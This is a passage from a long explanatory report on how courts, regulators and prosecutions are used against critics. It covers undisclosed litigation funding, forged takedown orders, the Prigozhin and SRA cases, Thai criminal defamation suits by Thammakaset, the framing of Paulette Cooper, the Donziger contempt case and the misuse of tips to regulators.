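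### What courts ask about funding

Nobody in the Florida case had to tell the court about Thiel's funding. English common law once treated paying for a stranger's lawsuit as a crime and a civil wrong, but England abolished both in 1967, and most US states have relaxed or dropped similar rules. The remaining rules mainly govern the relationship between lawyer and client. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer may accept payment from a third party only if the client gives informed consent and the payer does not interfere with the lawyer's judgement. The rules do not require the lawyer to tell the judge or the opponent.

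US federal courts have no general rule on disclosing funders. A company that sues has to name its parent company and any public company that owns at least 10% of its stock, so that judges can check for conflicts of interest. Some courts and states require more disclosure. In Wisconsin, since 2018, litigants have generally had to hand over any agreement that gives an outsider a share of the proceeds. That requirement would not have exposed Thiel if, as he said, he expected no money. The federal district court in New Jersey adopted a broader rule in 2021. It covers outsiders who pay in return for a non-monetary result as well as those who want a share, and parties have to say whether the funder must approve a settlement. The rule would probably cover a sponsor like Thiel, but the parties would not have to disclose why he was paying or which other suits he supported.

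English courts look at who funded a case mostly when deciding who should pay the legal costs. The loser normally pays the winner's costs, but a judge can also order someone outside the case to pay, so the winner can ask the court to make the loser name his backers. Judges have protected people from these orders if they gave money without seeking control or profit. In *Hamilton v Al Fayed* (2002), the Court of Appeal refused to make donors pay the costs of a libel action that the former MP Neil Hamilton had lost. A sponsor who picked the target and directed the case would have a much weaker claim to that protection, but the defendant would usually learn of him only after she had spent her money and won.

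A good argument against making every backer public is that donors who help an unpopular claimant could face retaliation. Civil rights groups in the United States have long paid for other people's lawsuits, and in *NAACP v. Button* (1963) the Supreme Court treated that work as constitutionally protected. Giving the funder's name to the judge in confidence would deal with conflicts of interest, but the defendant still would not know whom she was negotiating with.

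### Court orders that nobody contested

Clients of reputation firms often want a web page removed from search results, and a court order can help because Google often acts on such orders voluntarily. Law professor Eugene Volokh's *Shenanigans (Internet Takedown Edition)* (2021) examines how people exploited that policy. Volokh found his cases through Lumen, a public database to which Google forwards removal requests. According to Harvard Law School's *Shedding light on fraudulent takedown notices*, he used case numbers from those requests to look up the court records, and would otherwise have missed most of the cases.

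In 2016, someone asked Google to remove a newspaper article about a company called MergeworthRX from its search results. As Volokh recounts in *Someone Trying to Vanish My Article About People Trying to Vanish Articles*, the request included a forged Florida judgment finding the article libellous, and Google removed the page. The case number belonged to an unrelated dispute, and the company had never sued the reporter.

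Volokh found about 700 seemingly legitimate US libel orders that people had submitted to Google between 2012 and mid-October 2016, and more than 200 others that looked forged, fraudulent or highly suspicious.

| What Volokh found | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Apparently forged orders, including some from after October 2016 | over 90 |
| Real orders against a defendant who possibly did not exist | over 30 |
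| Real orders in which someone apparently falsely admitted writing the post | over 30 |
| Real orders used against official documents or news articles that the defendant had not written | 10 |
| Real orders with no serious attempt to find the defendant | 60 |

The forgeries never passed through a court, and Google seems to have caught most of them by checking public records. The other 130 or so are more troubling because judges issued them. They make up about 16% of the genuine orders in the collection, but this figure can't be applied to libel cases generally because the collection contains only orders that somebody sent to Google. Volokh thinks the evidence is weaker for the false admissions and the missing defendants than for the forgeries, and he warns that some of the 700 could involve frauds too subtle for him to catch.

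The courts made these mistakes because judges in civil cases rely on the opponent to expose a false claim, and these cases had no real opponent. If both sides appear to agree, a judge will usually approve the agreement without asking whether the defendant exists or wrote the post. A notary can confirm who signed an admission but not whether it is true. When a claimant says he cannot find the defendant, some courts accept a published notice, which the defendant will almost certainly never see, and then rule for the claimant by default. In an ordinary suit, the defendant would learn of the ruling when the claimant tried to collect, and could then have it set aside. Here the claimant wants nothing from the defendant, so the author of the page may never find out about the ruling.

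The people who benefit may not know what was done for them. In *CBS News Story on Forged Court Orders Aimed at Vanishing Posts*, Volokh quotes a CBS reporter asking how links that a client had paid $7,500 to remove ended up in a fake court order bearing the client's name. According to Lumen (2017), Texas's attorney general sued a California company that year over a business model that allegedly depended on falsified orders.

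Volokh supports the California Supreme Court's decision in *Hassell v. Bird*, which refused to let a libel order bind Yelp, a non-party to the case. His reason is that a website that is free to refuse an order can also ask questions about it. Somebody later tried to remove Volokh's own study from Google with a false copyright claim, and Google declined.

### The Appin dispute

A genuine court order can also affect people who never appeared before the judge. In November 2023 Reuters published an investigation describing Appin, an Indian company, as a leading cyberespionage firm that hacked for clients. Rajat Khare, a co-founder of Appin, has denied through his lawyers any part in illegal hacking. In December a Delhi court issued a preliminary order against the article in a lawsuit brought by a group calling itself the Association of Appin Training Centers. Reuters took the article down while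 it contested the order.

People acting for Appin then used the order against other publishers. The technology site Techdirt, which has a stake in the dispute and is openly hostile to Appin, reports that they demanded it remove its article about the takedown and accused it of violating the order by republishing parts of the Reuters story. Techdirt replied that it had not republished them and had never been a party to the case. Techdirt and the public-records site MuckRock refused to comply, with help from EFF lawyers, and Techdirt heard nothing more. Other publications complied, including the legal-affairs site Lawfare, which redacted an article.

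Reuters eventually persuaded the Indian court to reverse the order, and it put its investigation back online. About two years later, in September 2026, Lawfare's article was still redacted, according to Techdirt. That month, three members of the US Congress from both parties asked the Commerce Department to restrict Appin's access to American technology. They accused people connected with companies like Appin of using foreign courts to hide their activities from Americans.

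People who believe an article is false have an understandable reason to pursue copies of it, because a copy can do as much damage as the original. But the Delhi court's preliminary order was a weak basis for doing so, because the court had not yet decided whether the Reuters article was defamatory and the other publishers had had no chance to argue their side. Still, finding out whether a foreign order applies to it may cost a small site more than one article is worth.

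### Prigozhin's lawyers

Of these intermediaries, only law firms have a professional duty to refuse some requests. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) enforces that duty in England and Wales. Yevgeny Prigozhin's suit against Eliot Higgins of Bellingcat is a useful test of that duty, because Prigozhin later admitted that what Higgins had written was true.

Prigozhin sued through a London firm, Discreet Law. According to emails openDemocracy (2023) examined, his lawyers based the case on Higgins's tweets instead of the Bellingcat investigations the tweets promoted. This let Prigozhin sue in England, where Higgins lives, rather than in the Netherlands, where Bellingcat is based. The emails also suggest that Prigozhin expected a win to help his separate attempt to get the sanctions against him lifted. Higgins says the tweets contained no new accusations and linked to articles by CNN, Der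 Spiegel and Bellingcat.

Discreet Law withdrew after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The High Court's *Prigozhin -v- Higgins (privacy order)* (2022) shows that the firm asked for its application to leave the case to be heard in private, without Higgins, so Higgins's barrister had to go to court over that too. According to the Foreign Policy Centre's *Eliot Higgins, founder of Bellingcat, an open source news agency*, Mr Justice Nicklin struck out the claim because Prigozhin had disobeyed the court. The judge therefore never had to decide whether the suit was hopeless or abusive, which weakens any claim that the courts recognised it as a bad case.

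Higgins's solicitors, McCue Jury & Partners (2022), said that Discreet Law had left the case without following through on a request for the Treasury licence that would have let Prigozhin, who was under sanctions, pay towards Higgins's £70,000 bill. When he admitted founding Wagner, Prigozhin boasted of having won court cases on the subject, including abroad, and Meduza's *Prigozhin admits to creating PMC Wagner in 2014* (2022) quotes him as saying that "there should always be a place for sport".

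In November 2022 the SRA published a warning notice, *Strategic Lawsuits against Public Participation (SLAPPs)*, which told solicitors to recognise abusive litigation and decline to conduct it. They must take reasonable steps to satisfy themselves that a claim is properly arguable before they put it forward, even in a letter. They must not threaten consequences that the law does not allow, such as prison in a civil case, or label a letter confidential when it isn't. The warning signs the SRA lists include a client who wants to sue only individuals when a company would be the more suitable defendant. In a 2024 update, the SRA added imbalance of power and said that solicitors cannot leave the ethical limits of a case to the client, as Wiggin's *SLAPPs* explains.

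Higgins complained about Discreet Law in May 2022, and nearly two years later the SRA decided to take no action. In a letter to Baroness Stowell, who had asked for an explanation, the SRA (2025) said that Prigozhin had vehemently denied his links to Wagner and that it had found no evidence that the firm knew, or should have known, that he was lying. Discreet Law had done its own research, analysed the documents behind the sanctions and asked a specialist barrister to assess the claim. The SRA also looked into reports that the firm had accepted a utility bill in the name of Prigozhin's mother as proof of identity. It concluded that the firm had made more checks than required, because the anti-money-laundering rules on identity do not cover this kind of litigation.

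David Hooper, a media lawyer, called the SRA's investigation of Prigozhin's lawyers "supine", according to Legal Futures' *SRA investigation into Prigozhin lawyers was "supine"*. His criticism has force because three Western authorities had sanctioned Prigozhin partly over his connections to Wagner. But a government can be wrong about the grounds for a sanction, and if lawyers treated its accusation as proof, the client would have no way to challenge it.

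The harder problem is that the rule requires an arguable claim, and a confident liar can supply the facts or arguments for one. The SRA acknowledges in *Our approach to SLAPPs cases* that a claimant may abuse the system even when his solicitor acts competently and in good faith, and says that identifying SLAPPs is the court's job. In Higgins's case the SRA relied on the court, which never got as far as deciding whether the claim was a SLAPP.

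Lawyers have good reasons to resist a stricter test. If solicitors had to be convinced that a client was telling the truth, people with bad reputations would struggle to find a solicitor even when a newspaper had libelled them. The SRA agrees in its notice that making legal representation available to everyone is in the public interest. It also told Stowell that once a proper argument exists, solicitors must advance the client's case as he instructs. These reasons explain why a firm may act for someone like Prigozhin, but solicitors are also free to turn a client away. English barristers, by contrast, generally have to accept work within their competence under the cab-rank rule.

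### What the regulator can see

The SRA has had little success in disciplining lawyers over such conduct. Higgins quotes its 2024/25 annual report, which lists about 300 reports of abusive litigation since 2022 and 97 formal investigations, of which 31 were still open. He says none of those cases has ended with a lasting finding that a lawyer or firm breached its duties over a SLAPP.

In its letter to Stowell, the SRA cited a £50,000 fine as a success. A disciplinary tribunal had fined the solicitor Ashley Hurst for labelling an email "without prejudice" to stop the tax campaigner Dan Neidle from publishing it, though the tribunal said the conduct was not a SLAPP. The Law Society's *Hurst v SRA* explains that the High Court later overturned the decision in full, finding it unfair and legally mistaken. The SRA also prosecuted Claire Gill, a partner at the law firm Carter-Ruck, over a letter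 she sent in 2017 for the fraudulent cryptocurrency business OneCoin. The tribunal dismissed that case without a full hearing. In July 2026 the SRA dropped its appeal and agreed to pay her costs, according to 5RB's *SRA Withdraws Appeal Against Carter-Ruck Partner and Agrees to Pay Costs*. These results could mean that few solicitors break the rules or that the SRA can rarely prove it when they do.

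Proof has since become harder to get. Legal professional privilege keeps confidential what clients and lawyers tell each other for legal advice or a lawsuit. The SRA had long said it could demand this material from a solicitor under investigation. While investigating Carter-Ruck's work for the businessman Mohamed Amersi, who had brought data protection and defamation claims, it ordered the firm to hand over documents from his files. Amersi objected, and he and the firm went to court.

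On 21 September 2026 Mr Justice Butcher ruled against the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA). Mondaq's *Carter Ruck v SRA* sets out his reasoning. Legal privilege is a fundamental right, and Parliament can override it only in express words or by necessary implication. The section of the Solicitors Act 1974 on which the SRA relied does not mention privilege. The SRA argued that it could not do its job properly without the privileged documents, but the judge held that making an investigation harder is different from defeating the purpose of the law. He also noted that, before the law took its present form in 2007, the House of Lords had considered an amendment that would have expressly overridden privilege, but its supporters withdrew it after the government opposed it.

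The SRA can still investigate what a firm wrote to a critic, because a threatening letter to an opponent is not a private conversation with a client. But it will usually need the client's consent to find out what he told his solicitor or what advice he received, and in a suspected SLAPP the client is the person accused of abusing the courts. If the quarry company's director had sent his email about Lind's planning hearing to a solicitor while asking for legal advice, the SRA would probably not be able to demand it.

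Legal Futures' *Carter-Ruck appeal set for April as SRA reviews 1,000 cases* (2026) reported in December that about 1,000 of the SRA's 2,000 active investigations were on hold while the regulator worked out which ones the ruling affected. Jonathan Peddie, who runs the SRA's investigations, said the evidence of abusive litigation lies in communications between client and solicitor, and that it was surprising for a firm to block an inquiry into its own conduct. Richard Moorhead, an expert on legal ethics, thought Carter-Ruck had quite a strong case in purely legal terms and did not blame the firm for bringing it.

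Amersi's lawyers at BCL Solicitors say the ruling protects every client, according to the Solicitors Journal's *High Court clarifies legal privilege protection*. That includes critics, who need to be frank with their lawyers when somebody sues them. The SRA argues that handing documents to a regulator in confidence does not infringe the client's privilege, because the client can still assert it against everyone else. The Supreme Court will hear the SRA's appeal in April 2027.

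## Criminal complaints and private prosecutions

Anyone who sues a critic, even with a sponsor's money, has to keep paying lawyers. Accusing the critic of a crime is usually much cheaper. If the authorities take up the complaint, public employees gather the evidence and argue the case, and the critic may go to prison.

### From a report to a trial

The police usually act first. They can decline to pursue a report, for instance because they think it describes a civil dispute. If they investigate, they can question the critic and, usually with a judge's warrant, search her home and take her phone. This can expose a journalist's sources before anyone has charged her.

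A prosecutor then decides whether to charge the critic, based on whether the evidence is likely to lead to a conviction and, in many countries, whether a trial would serve the public interest. For serious charges, US federal prosecutors also need the approval of a grand jury, a panel of citizens that normally hears only the prosecutor's side. The court then summons the critic or orders her arrest, and a judge may require her to post bail or surrender her passport.

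In a private prosecution, a private person or lawyer conducts the criminal case instead of the public prosecutor. This removes some of these checks, so judges have to do more of the screening.

| Step | Who can stop a public prosecution | Who can stop a private one in England and Wales | Who can stop a private one in Thailand |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Report and investigation** | The police | Nobody but the complainant, whose own lawyers can collect the evidence | Nobody but the complainant, who can go straight to court |
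| **Charge** | The prosecutor, and sometimes a grand jury | A magistrates' court, by refusing to issue a summons | A judge, at a preliminary hearing |
| **Before trial** | The prosecutor, and sometimes a judge | The Director of Public Prosecutions, by taking over the case and ending it, or a judge | A judge, if the complainant acted in bad faith |
| **Trial** | A judge or jury, by acquitting | A judge, magistrates or jury, by acquitting | A judge, by acquitting |

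Private prosecution can help a real victim when the police are lazy or are protecting someone, and English judges have defended it as a safeguard against official inaction. It can also be cheap, because in more serious cases an English court can order payment of a private prosecutor's reasonable costs from public funds even if the accused is not convicted. Spain lets citizens take part in many prosecutions as accusers even if the alleged crime did not harm them, so a Spanish sponsor may not need to find a victim.

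### Paulette Cooper and the bomb threats

Even where only a public prosecutor can bring charges, an accuser can mislead the prosecutor with false evidence. In 1971 the American journalist Paulette Cooper published *The Scandal of Scientology*, which criticized the Church of Scientology. Her publisher withdrew the book when faced with defamation suits in five countries, according to a magazine article from the time, reposted as *Federal prosecutors unveil the astonishing intrigues of the Scientology church* (2013).

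In December 1972 the church's New York branch reported two anonymous bomb threats, written on Cooper's stationery with her fingerprints on it. A woman who said she was collecting money for a farm workers' union had taken the paper from Cooper's apartment shortly before. In May 1973 a federal grand jury indicted Cooper on two counts of sending the threats and one of perjury for denying that she had sent them. She faced up to 15 years in prison.

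The prosecutor dismissed the charges two years later, according to *Scientology Critics Assail* (Rawitch and Gillette, 1978). By then Cooper had spent $28,000 on her defence, roughly $200,000 in today's money, and another $4,000 on therapy. The dismissal did not establish whether she had done what she was charged with.

In April 1976 the Guardian's Office, the church department that handled intelligence and public relations, drew up a new plan called Operation Freakout. The Boston Globe (1979) described it after a court released the documents. A Scientologist with a voice like Cooper's would phone an Arab consulate in New York and threaten to bomb it. The planners would also send a threat on paper with her fingerprints. Another member would pose as her in a laundromat and make a threat, which the church would report to the FBI. The aim was to have Cooper locked up in a prison or mental institution,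 "or at least to hit her so hard that she drops her attacks."

One planner thought the scheme would work because the FBI already believed that Cooper had sent the earlier threats, although that accusation was false and had never led to a conviction.

The Guardian's Office never carried out the plan. In June 1976 two of its agents were caught trying to burgle a courthouse in Washington, and in July 1977 the FBI raided church offices there and in Los Angeles. The Church of Scientology (1977) called the raids police-state retaliation for its attempts to reform government. The FBI seized the Freakout plan and a memo listing, among completed jobs, a conspiracy to have a woman arrested for a felony she had not committed. The memo used a code name for Cooper. *Files Show Spy Reported Woman's Intimate Words* (Marshall, 1980) describes meeting her at the Washington courthouse, where she was going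 through cartons of the seized papers and asked Marshall to look out for any mention of Freakout.

The church said that the papers showed the acts of only a few members, and that Cooper had signed an affidavit admitting 52 errors or misleading points in her book. Errors in a book could be grounds for suing its author, but they could not justify faking a bomb threat. Nine Scientologists went to prison over the wider campaign of burglary and theft. No one was ever charged with framing Cooper, and the church settled with her out of court in 1985.

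Cooper told the grand jury that she had not sent the letters and that she suspected a church official of sending them to himself. But her fingerprints were on the paper and she had an obvious grudge, so the jurors treated her denial as perjury. The FBI found the proof of her innocence during a search over other crimes. If the Guardian's Office had burned its files, her case would probably still look like a weak one that prosecutors dropped, so nobody can say how common such framing is.

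### Criminal defamation

Criminal defamation laws let the state punish someone for damaging another person's reputation, so a complainant can seek a critic's prosecution for the criticism itself, without planting evidence. England abolished the offence in 2010, but many countries keep it. Only five EU member states had repealed their criminal defamation laws when CASE published its 2024 report. CASE found that a convicted critic could face up to three years in prison in Italy, and that some Slovak cases carried sentences of two to eight years. Republika Srpska, one of the two entities that make up Bosnia and Herzegovina, reintroduced the offence in July 2023, and complainants there had filed more than 50 criminal defamation charges by March 2024.

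The offence removes much of the complainant's financial risk. If the quarry company in the invented example sued Anna Lind, it would have to spend up to €110,000 to reach a verdict. If it persuaded a prosecutor to charge her instead, it would pay for little more than a written complaint. Lind would still need a lawyer, and she would risk more than money. A judge might require bail or stop her from travelling before the trial, and if convicted she could lose a job or a visa even if she never went to prison.

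Thailand probably has the best-documented use of criminal defamation by private complainants. Defamation carries up to one year in prison there, or two if the accused published the statement. *Solving SLAPPs*, a report for the Clooney Foundation for Justice, explains that complainants can go to the police or file directly with a court (Farrington and Kaewjullakarn, 2024). They can also claim damages within the criminal case. If they sue separately, the civil court must accept the facts as the criminal court found them, according to Chambers' *Defamation & Reputation Management 2026* (2026), so a successful state prosecution can prove most of the civil case. Thai law also lets complainants withdraw a defamation complaint, and they can offer to do so in return for an apology or a deleted post.

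The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 (2024) cites court statistics showing more than 25,000 criminal defamation cases in Thailand since 2015. The group reported in *Truth be told* (2021) that conviction rates in cases brought by public prosecutors have regularly exceeded 80%. By contrast, Farrington and Kaewjullakarn found no final convictions in 36 cases from 2019 to 2023 that they classed as SLAPPs, and every case decided after a trial ended in acquittal.

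These findings don't conflict, because most of the 25,000 cases are probably ordinary quarrels, some with guilty pleas. Farrington and Kaewjullakarn selected cases partly for signs of weakness, such as a missing legal basis, so they could expect few convictions. But a Thai critic who has just received a summons may know only the general figure, conclude that she is likely to lose, and give in to a complaint that a court would reject.

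The 36 cases took almost two years on average. Public prosecutors brought nearly half of them, at the request of businesses, politicians or officials protecting private interests. Police investigators never recommended against prosecution, and prosecutors refused to proceed in only four cases. Some investigators and prosecutors feared that the complainant would take legal action against them if they stopped a case, which weakens the review meant to protect the target.

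### Thammakaset

In 2016, fourteen migrant workers from Myanmar complained to the authorities about conditions on the farm of Thammakaset, a Thai poultry company. The labour department in Lopburi province ordered the company to pay them 1.7 million baht (about $52,000) in back wages, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in January 2019, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Thammakaset lawsuits against former workers*.

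In October 2016 Thammakaset filed a criminal case against all 14 workers over their complaint to the National Human Rights Commission, claiming that they had damaged its reputation with false accusations. The court dismissed the case in 2018, finding that some details in the complaint were inaccurate but that the workers had complained in good faith to defend their rights. The company had earlier accused two of the workers of stealing the timecards that they had shown to labour inspectors as proof of their working hours.

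Thammakaset then filed complaints against people who had publicised the dispute, including a labour activist who had posted about the charges against the workers and another person who had tweeted about a film in which the workers described their treatment. When other activists posted messages supporting the people already accused, the company filed complaints against them too.

FIDH's *Thailand*, a running record by an international federation of human rights groups, lists 39 criminal and civil cases against 23 defendants since 2016. It describes only 20 proceedings, so the total seems to count each defendant in a joint case separately. By the end of August 2023, the company had lost 14 of the 20 proceedings in court. Public prosecutors had declined two more, and the company had dropped one, a civil claim for five million baht, after the defendant agreed to express regret if anything in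 the film was misleading. The other three were unresolved. In two of them, courts had issued arrest warrants for a former worker, Tun Tun Win, who had missed hearings. He had not known about either complaint when the judges allowed it to proceed.

In November 2017 the company Thammakaset complained to the police about a tweet by Suchanee Cloitre, a television reporter. Prosecutors decided in October 2018 not to charge her. That would have ended the matter in a system where only public prosecutors can bring criminal cases, but five months later the company filed its own case over the same alleged offence. In December 2019 a trial court found Suchanee guilty and sentenced her to two years in prison. She was free on bail while she appealed. An appeals court overturned the conviction in October 2020, and the Supreme Court confirmed her acquittal in August 2022, almost five years after the first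 complaint.

The company may have believed it could win its cases, despite its poor record in court. One trial judge agreed with it, and others thought several of its complaints strong enough for a trial. But a company that mainly wanted to correct false claims had little reason to pursue people for sympathising with earlier defendants. The last big case concerned 30 sympathetic posts and reposts by three women. A Bangkok court acquitted them in August 2023, nearly four years after the first complaints. Fortify Rights' *Bangkok Court acquits three women human rights defenders of criminal defamation* quotes one of the women, Puttanee Kangkun, as saying that the company had "consumed our time, resources, and spirits".

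### Thailand's rule against bad-faith prosecutions

Section 161/1 of Thailand's Criminal Procedure Code, in force since 2019, seemed to fit these cases. It requires a court to dismiss a private prosecution if the complainant filed it in bad faith or distorted the facts to harass the defendant. Section 165/2 lets the defendant present evidence and arguments at the preliminary hearing. The government told UN experts that such hearings screen out frivolous cases and cited Section 161/1 as a further safeguard, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Thai Govt. responds to joint communication*.

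Preliminary hearings stopped some of Thammakaset's complaints, including one against a university lecturer whom it blamed for sharing a news release on Facebook. Section 161/1 was much less effective. In 2020, all three women in the 2023 case asked the court to dismiss complaints against them under both rules. FIDH records that the judges refused each time, so the women had to wait three years for a verdict that rested partly on their good faith. Farrington and Kaewjullakarn found no successful petition under Section 161/1 in their 36 cases. They report that courts did not answer the petitions, which is hard to reconcile with the refusals FIDH describes.

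The International Commission of Jurists' *Thailand* (2026) points out that the section did not define bad faith, explain how a defendant should invoke it or set a deadline for the court. In May 2026 the president of the Supreme Court published guidance listing signs of bad faith, including filing in a court far from the defendant's home for no good reason, bringing several cases over the same facts, and prosecuting someone for campaigning on labour rights. Much of what Thammakaset did would match that list.

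The guidance still covers only private prosecutions. A complainant can avoid it by going to the police and, if a prosecutor takes the case, can keep some control by joining as co-plaintiff. Courts rarely hold preliminary hearings in such cases because they assume that the prosecutor has already checked the evidence, so complaints are screened less strictly than in private prosecutions.

Thairath's *Peoples Party Proposes "Anti-SLAPP" Bill to Remove Criminal Defamation Penalties* (2026) describes an opposition bill that would remove criminal penalties for defamation and let police and prosecutors dismiss abusive cases. Thairath also reported that in August a representative of the attorney general's office promised to write to prosecutors in two provinces where villagers and journalists were facing complaints, urging caution. In April Human Rights Watch's *Thailand* (2026) reported that a government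 minister had filed criminal defamation cases over reports implying that he was involved in a bribery scheme. The country's anti-corruption commission was reviewing those allegations at the time.

### Steven Donziger's contempt case

US federal law does not normally let private people prosecute crimes. Contempt of court, which covers disobeying a judge's order, is an exception, and Steven Donziger's case shows why the exception is controversial.

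Donziger, a New York lawyer, represented Ecuadorians who blamed the oil company Texaco, later bought by Chevron, for polluting their part of the Amazon. In 2011 an Ecuadorian court ruled against Chevron, and the country's highest court later set the damages at about $9.5 billion. Chevron sued Donziger in New York, where Judge Lewis Kaplan found in 2014 that Donziger had obtained the Ecuadorian judgment by fraud. According to Kaplan, Donziger's team had secretly written most of a report that the Ecuadorian court believed was by a neutral expert, and had written the judgment itself after promising the Ecuadorian judge $500,000.

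A federal appeals court upheld Kaplan's decision in 2016, and an international arbitration tribunal also found fraud in 2018. Donziger denies the bribery. His supporters point out that Chevron paid a key witness, a former Ecuadorian judge who later admitted that parts of his story were untrue. But Kaplan also relied on passages in the Ecuadorian judgment that matched unpublished documents from Donziger's team, and this overlap is harder to explain away. Kaplan did not decide whether the oil company had polluted the forest.

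While Chevron was trying to enforce the New York ruling, Kaplan ordered Donziger to hand over his computers and phones so that an expert could copy them. Donziger refused, arguing that this would expose confidential communications with his clients. In July 2019 Kaplan charged him with criminal contempt for disobeying this and other orders. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan declined the case, citing a lack of resources. Federal rules require a judge to appoint another lawyer if the government declines to prosecute a contempt charge, so Kaplan appointed lawyers from a private firm.

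Kaplan also chose the trial judge, Loretta Preska, instead of having one assigned at random. Donziger had spent almost two years confined to his home when Preska, sitting without a jury, found him guilty on six counts in July 2021. In October she sentenced him to six months in prison, the longest sentence she could give without a jury.

Donziger objected that the firm had recently had Chevron as a client. In *Young v. United States ex rel. Vuitton* (1987), the Supreme Court had barred judges from appointing as prosecutors lawyers who represent the party that benefits from the disputed order. Preska held that the firm's past work for Chevron was not enough to disqualify its lawyers. A UN panel on arbitrary detention concluded in 2021 that Donziger's confinement was unlawful.

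The constitutional objection is that a judge should not be able to revive a prosecution the government has refused. The appeals court rejected it two to one in 2022, reasoning that the attorney general could still have supervised the private prosecutors. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case the next year. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissented, arguing that judges have no more power to start prosecutions than prosecutors have to judge the people they charge. The Supreme Court's answer to this argument in *Vuitton* was that courts could not enforce their orders if they had to depend on another branch to punish disobedience.

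Chevron did not bring the contempt charges, so calling the case a company's private prosecution of a critic is misleading, although Chevron benefited from the orders and had asked for access to the devices. Donziger's fraud and disobedience were good reasons to bring him to court, but they did not justify letting the judge whose orders he had defied pick both the prosecutor and the judge who tried him.

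### Why false accusers seldom pay

A person who has defeated a false charge can sue the accuser for malicious prosecution. She usually has to prove that the accuser started the case or caused the authorities to start it, that it ended in her favour, that he had no reasonable grounds for it, and that he acted with malice. Malice here means a purpose other than bringing an offender to justice. In some places she must also show a particular kind of harm.

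The accuser can often answer that the police and prosecutor made their own decisions. That defence is weaker if the accuser lied about something only he could know. In the English case *Martin v Watson* (1995), a woman had falsely told the police that her neighbour had exposed himself to her. The House of Lords held her responsible for the prosecution because the officers had no practical way to check her story.

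A lack of reasonable grounds is harder to prove in speech cases, because the accuser may have reported the critic's words accurately and only exaggerated their illegality. In most US states, a conviction at trial counts as proof of reasonable grounds even if a higher court later overturns it, unless the accuser obtained it by fraud or similar means. Suchanee would probably lose there, even though Thailand's Supreme Court found her innocent. Cooper had a much better claim on the facts, but for four years she could not prove it. Critics who sue for malicious prosecution must also pay for a second case after paying for the first.

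Suing for defamation over the accusation is usually no easier. Many legal systems make reports to the police privileged, so the accused cannot sue over their contents. In some places the privilege is absolute, while in others the accuser loses it if he acted with malice. The privilege exists because real victims might otherwise stay silent. A woman who reports a rape cannot know whether a jury will convict, and an acquittal may mean only that the jury had a reasonable doubt. If the man could then sue her, he could put her through years of litigation for having gone to the police.

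California long treated reports to the police as absolutely privileged. In *Hagberg v. California Federal Bank* (2004), a bank had called the police about a customer's cheque that turned out to be genuine, and officers had handcuffed her. The state's Supreme Court ruled that she could not sue over the call even if the bank had acted maliciously. The court still allowed claims for malicious prosecution, but these were no use to someone the police had released without charge.

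The legislature narrowed the privilege from January 2021, after several widely publicised calls to the police about Black people who had done nothing wrong. The privilege still protects honest mistakes, but it no longer protects someone who falsely reports a crime, or another reason for police to intervene, if they know the report is false or recklessly ignore whether it is true. The change also covers many false emergency calls.

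A person with a grudge can abuse the exception by alleging that an honest report was a deliberate lie. Thammakaset made much the same allegation against its workers when it prosecuted them for giving false information to an official. The workers had no immunity, only the right to defend themselves. The company filed the case in October 2016, and the courts did not finally end it until May 2019. In March 2025 Thailand's parliament granted protection from civil, criminal and disciplinary liability to people who give information to the anti-corruption commission in good faith. A company that wants to punish an informant could still dispute that he acted in good faith.

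## Complaints and tip-offs to regulators and enforcement agencies

Anti-corruption commissions protect their informants because they would learn very little without them. Most other agencies also depend on outsiders for information, since they cannot inspect every business themselves. If the accounts appear to be in order, the only people who notice a fraud may be the employee who forged the invoices or a competitor who cannot explain the firm's profits. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, reported in 2024 that tips had exposed 43% of the workplace frauds its members described in a survey, about three times as many as internal audits had.

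### How agencies choose their cases

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market, received more than 45,000 tips, complaints and referrals in the year to September 2024, including more than 14,000 from just two people. The SEC brought 583 enforcement actions that year, many of which did not start with a tip. Staff therefore have to sort submissions quickly, based on whether the matter falls within the agency's powers, how serious and specific the allegation is, and whether the sender has supplied anything they can check. Political leaders may also have told them what to look for. Some licensing boards have less choice because they must by law look into every complaint, so the complainant largely decides who has to answer questions.

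An agency short of staff would ideally rank cases by the chance that investigators find a violation, multiplied by the harm they could stop and divided by the hours they need. A ready-made file on a named person mainly reduces those hours.

Suppose Anna Lind, our invented critic of the quarry, is now treasurer of a small charity that campaigns against it. The company sends the charity regulator a file on her with screenshots, dates and the rule she may have broken by filing accounts late. Investigators could check it in 4 hours, with a 10% chance of finding a breach that did €1,000 of harm. The same morning, the regulator receives a one-paragraph tip that somebody at a hospice is stealing donations. Checking the tip would take 40 hours, with a 20% chance of uncovering a €50,000 theft.

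The hospice is the better case because it involves €250 of expected harm per hour of investigation, ten times the €25 for Lind. But if managers judge the office by how many violations it finds, Lind's case is five times better. Without the company's file, investigators would have needed 40 hours for Lind as well, and her case would have ranked below the hospice on both measures.

The file also saves the official time because the company has already decided what is relevant. If the company leaves out the extension that the regulator gave Lind, the official could confirm every line and still reach the wrong conclusion.

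Regulators can overlook even a thorough complaint. Between 2000 and 2008, Harry Markopolos, who had worked for a competing investment firm, repeatedly sent the SEC detailed reasons to think that Bernard Madoff was running a fraud. Madoff's fund was the largest Ponzi scheme in history, but the SEC did not uncover it before he confessed. An agency that dismisses every complainant with a grudge or a commercial interest will miss cases like this one.

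### Deceived, careless or willing

An agency may pursue the wrong person because an informant deceived it with evidence that a competent official would have believed, such as the fake bomb threats used to frame Paulette Cooper, which were written on paper with her fingerprints on it. Officials may also have carelessly skipped an ordinary check that would have exposed the problem. In other cases, the agency's leaders already want to act against a certain kind of person, and the informant supplies names.

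Deceived or careless officials would have stopped if they had known the truth, though the careless ones could have learned it with a phone call. Willing officials would have carried on, perhaps with a different name. Prosecuting liars may deter deception, and a duty to verify tips would reduce carelessness. Neither does much about an agency that is willing to act on the tip anyway, so its target usually needs a court to intervene.

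### Wirecard and BaFin

Wirecard was a German payments company in the country's main stock index. According to Brown's *Reckoning begins for BaFin after it pursued Wirecard foes, not fraudsters*, investors, analysts and journalists had noticed irregularities in its business for more than a decade before it collapsed. BaFin, the German financial regulator, spent part of that time investigating the critics.

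On 30 January 2019 the Financial Times reported that Wirecard suspected one of its executives in Singapore of using forged contracts. More articles followed, and the share price fell sharply. Police in Singapore searched Wirecard's offices there on 8 February.

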